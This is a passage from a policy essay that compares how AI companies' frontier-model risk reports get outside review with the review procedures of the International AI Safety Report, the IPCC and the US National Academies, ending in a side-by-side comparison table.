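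Governments do not always publish their rules for AI companies. In August 2026, American officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to end confusion over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not making the rules public. A secret rule can still improve an assessment, for instance by making a company run a better test, but outsiders can't check whether the company ran one.

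### Three scientific bodies

Scientific bodies have much longer experience of answering critics. Their authors summarise published research and have no product to release, so some of their rules would not suit a company. But these authors also have to decide what to do when a reviewer disagrees with a draft.

The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, is the newest of the three. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society groups. The chair and the writers keep full control of the content, so governments cannot remove sentences they object to.

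This means the writers don't have to find wording that every government will accept, but nobody outside the writing team has to confirm that they dealt with a good objection. The report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments with replies, so readers can't see which criticisms the writers rejected, or why.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments more power and readers more information. Any expert can register to comment on the first draft of each report. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. Each chapter has review editors, who did not write it and must check that its authors consider every substantive comment. Afterwards the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Governments finally approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to keep it consistent with the chapters. People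 disagree about whether the result is too mild or too alarming.

The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 per author. An author with that many comments will answer some in a few words.

Requiring authors to reply to reviewers' comments does not ensure that they correct errors. The panel's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but nobody made the authors fix it. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that examined the panel's procedures in 2010, found that the authors had not adequately considered some of those comments, and it recommended a stronger role for the review editors. Because the panel publishes comments, outsiders could at least discover what had gone wrong.

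The US National Academies, which reviewed the Kansas laboratory's risk assessment for Congress, also have their own reports reviewed before release. They choose a group of outside experts and send them the full draft. The committee that wrote the draft must respond to the comments in writing, without knowing which reviewer made which comment. The Academies release the report to its sponsor and the public only after independent overseers decide that the responses are adequate.

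The published report names the reviewers and states that they were not asked to endorse its conclusions and did not see the final draft. An AI company could add such a notice to a risk report at no cost. With one in the gpt-oss model card, readers would have known that METR's involvement did not mean METR agreed with OpenAI's conclusion.

The Academies keep the comments and responses confidential. Reviewers can therefore be blunt, but readers have to trust the overseers. Readers of the climate panel's reports can check the review themselves, but they have to search through tens of thousands of comments.

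Each of the climate panel's reports takes years, so copying its full procedure would be pointless for a model that its developer will replace within months. The Academies' rule could work much faster. METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 report left 15 issues open, and Anthropic could have written a paragraph on each within days. Someone other than Anthropic or METR, perhaps chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could then have judged whether the answers dealt with the objections.

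### The arrangements side by side

The entries for companies describe written rules, and companies have sometimes done more than those rules require. "By agreement" means that the developer and the outsider settle the matter privately.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they see | When | Who may edit their text | What becomes public | Must the author answer objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
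| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The whole report, possibly divided among reviewers | Normally after executives approve the report | Nobody, but reviewers must omit confidential details | The reviewers' report | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | During training and internal use | OpenAI may request redactions | Reports by the assessors | No public commitment |
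| Google DeepMind and Meta (2025 frameworks) | The company, if it wants any | By agreement | No fixed point | By agreement | No required review | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must explain its choice | The model | Before release, with some access afterwards | Evaluators control publication, within confidentiality | Often only a summary of the model report | Only to the AI Office, if it asks |
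| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants any | By agreement | Disclosure due at release | By agreement | How far outsiders were involved | No |
| White House Accord | Each company | Controls, monitoring and detection | After hiring, due by 31 December 2026 | Not specified | Nothing required | The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed |
| UK and US government testers | The government bodies do the tests | The model, by agreement | Often before release | By agreement | Some results | No |
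| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate the panel, and other reviewers also comment | Drafts | Before publication | Comments stay private | The report and reviewers' names | Not publicly |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Experts register themselves, and governments also comment | Full drafts | In several rounds before publication | Nobody | Drafts, comments and replies | Yes, in writing |
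| US National Academies | The Academies | The full draft | Before release | Comments stay private | The report and reviewers' names | Yes, and overseers must be satisfied |
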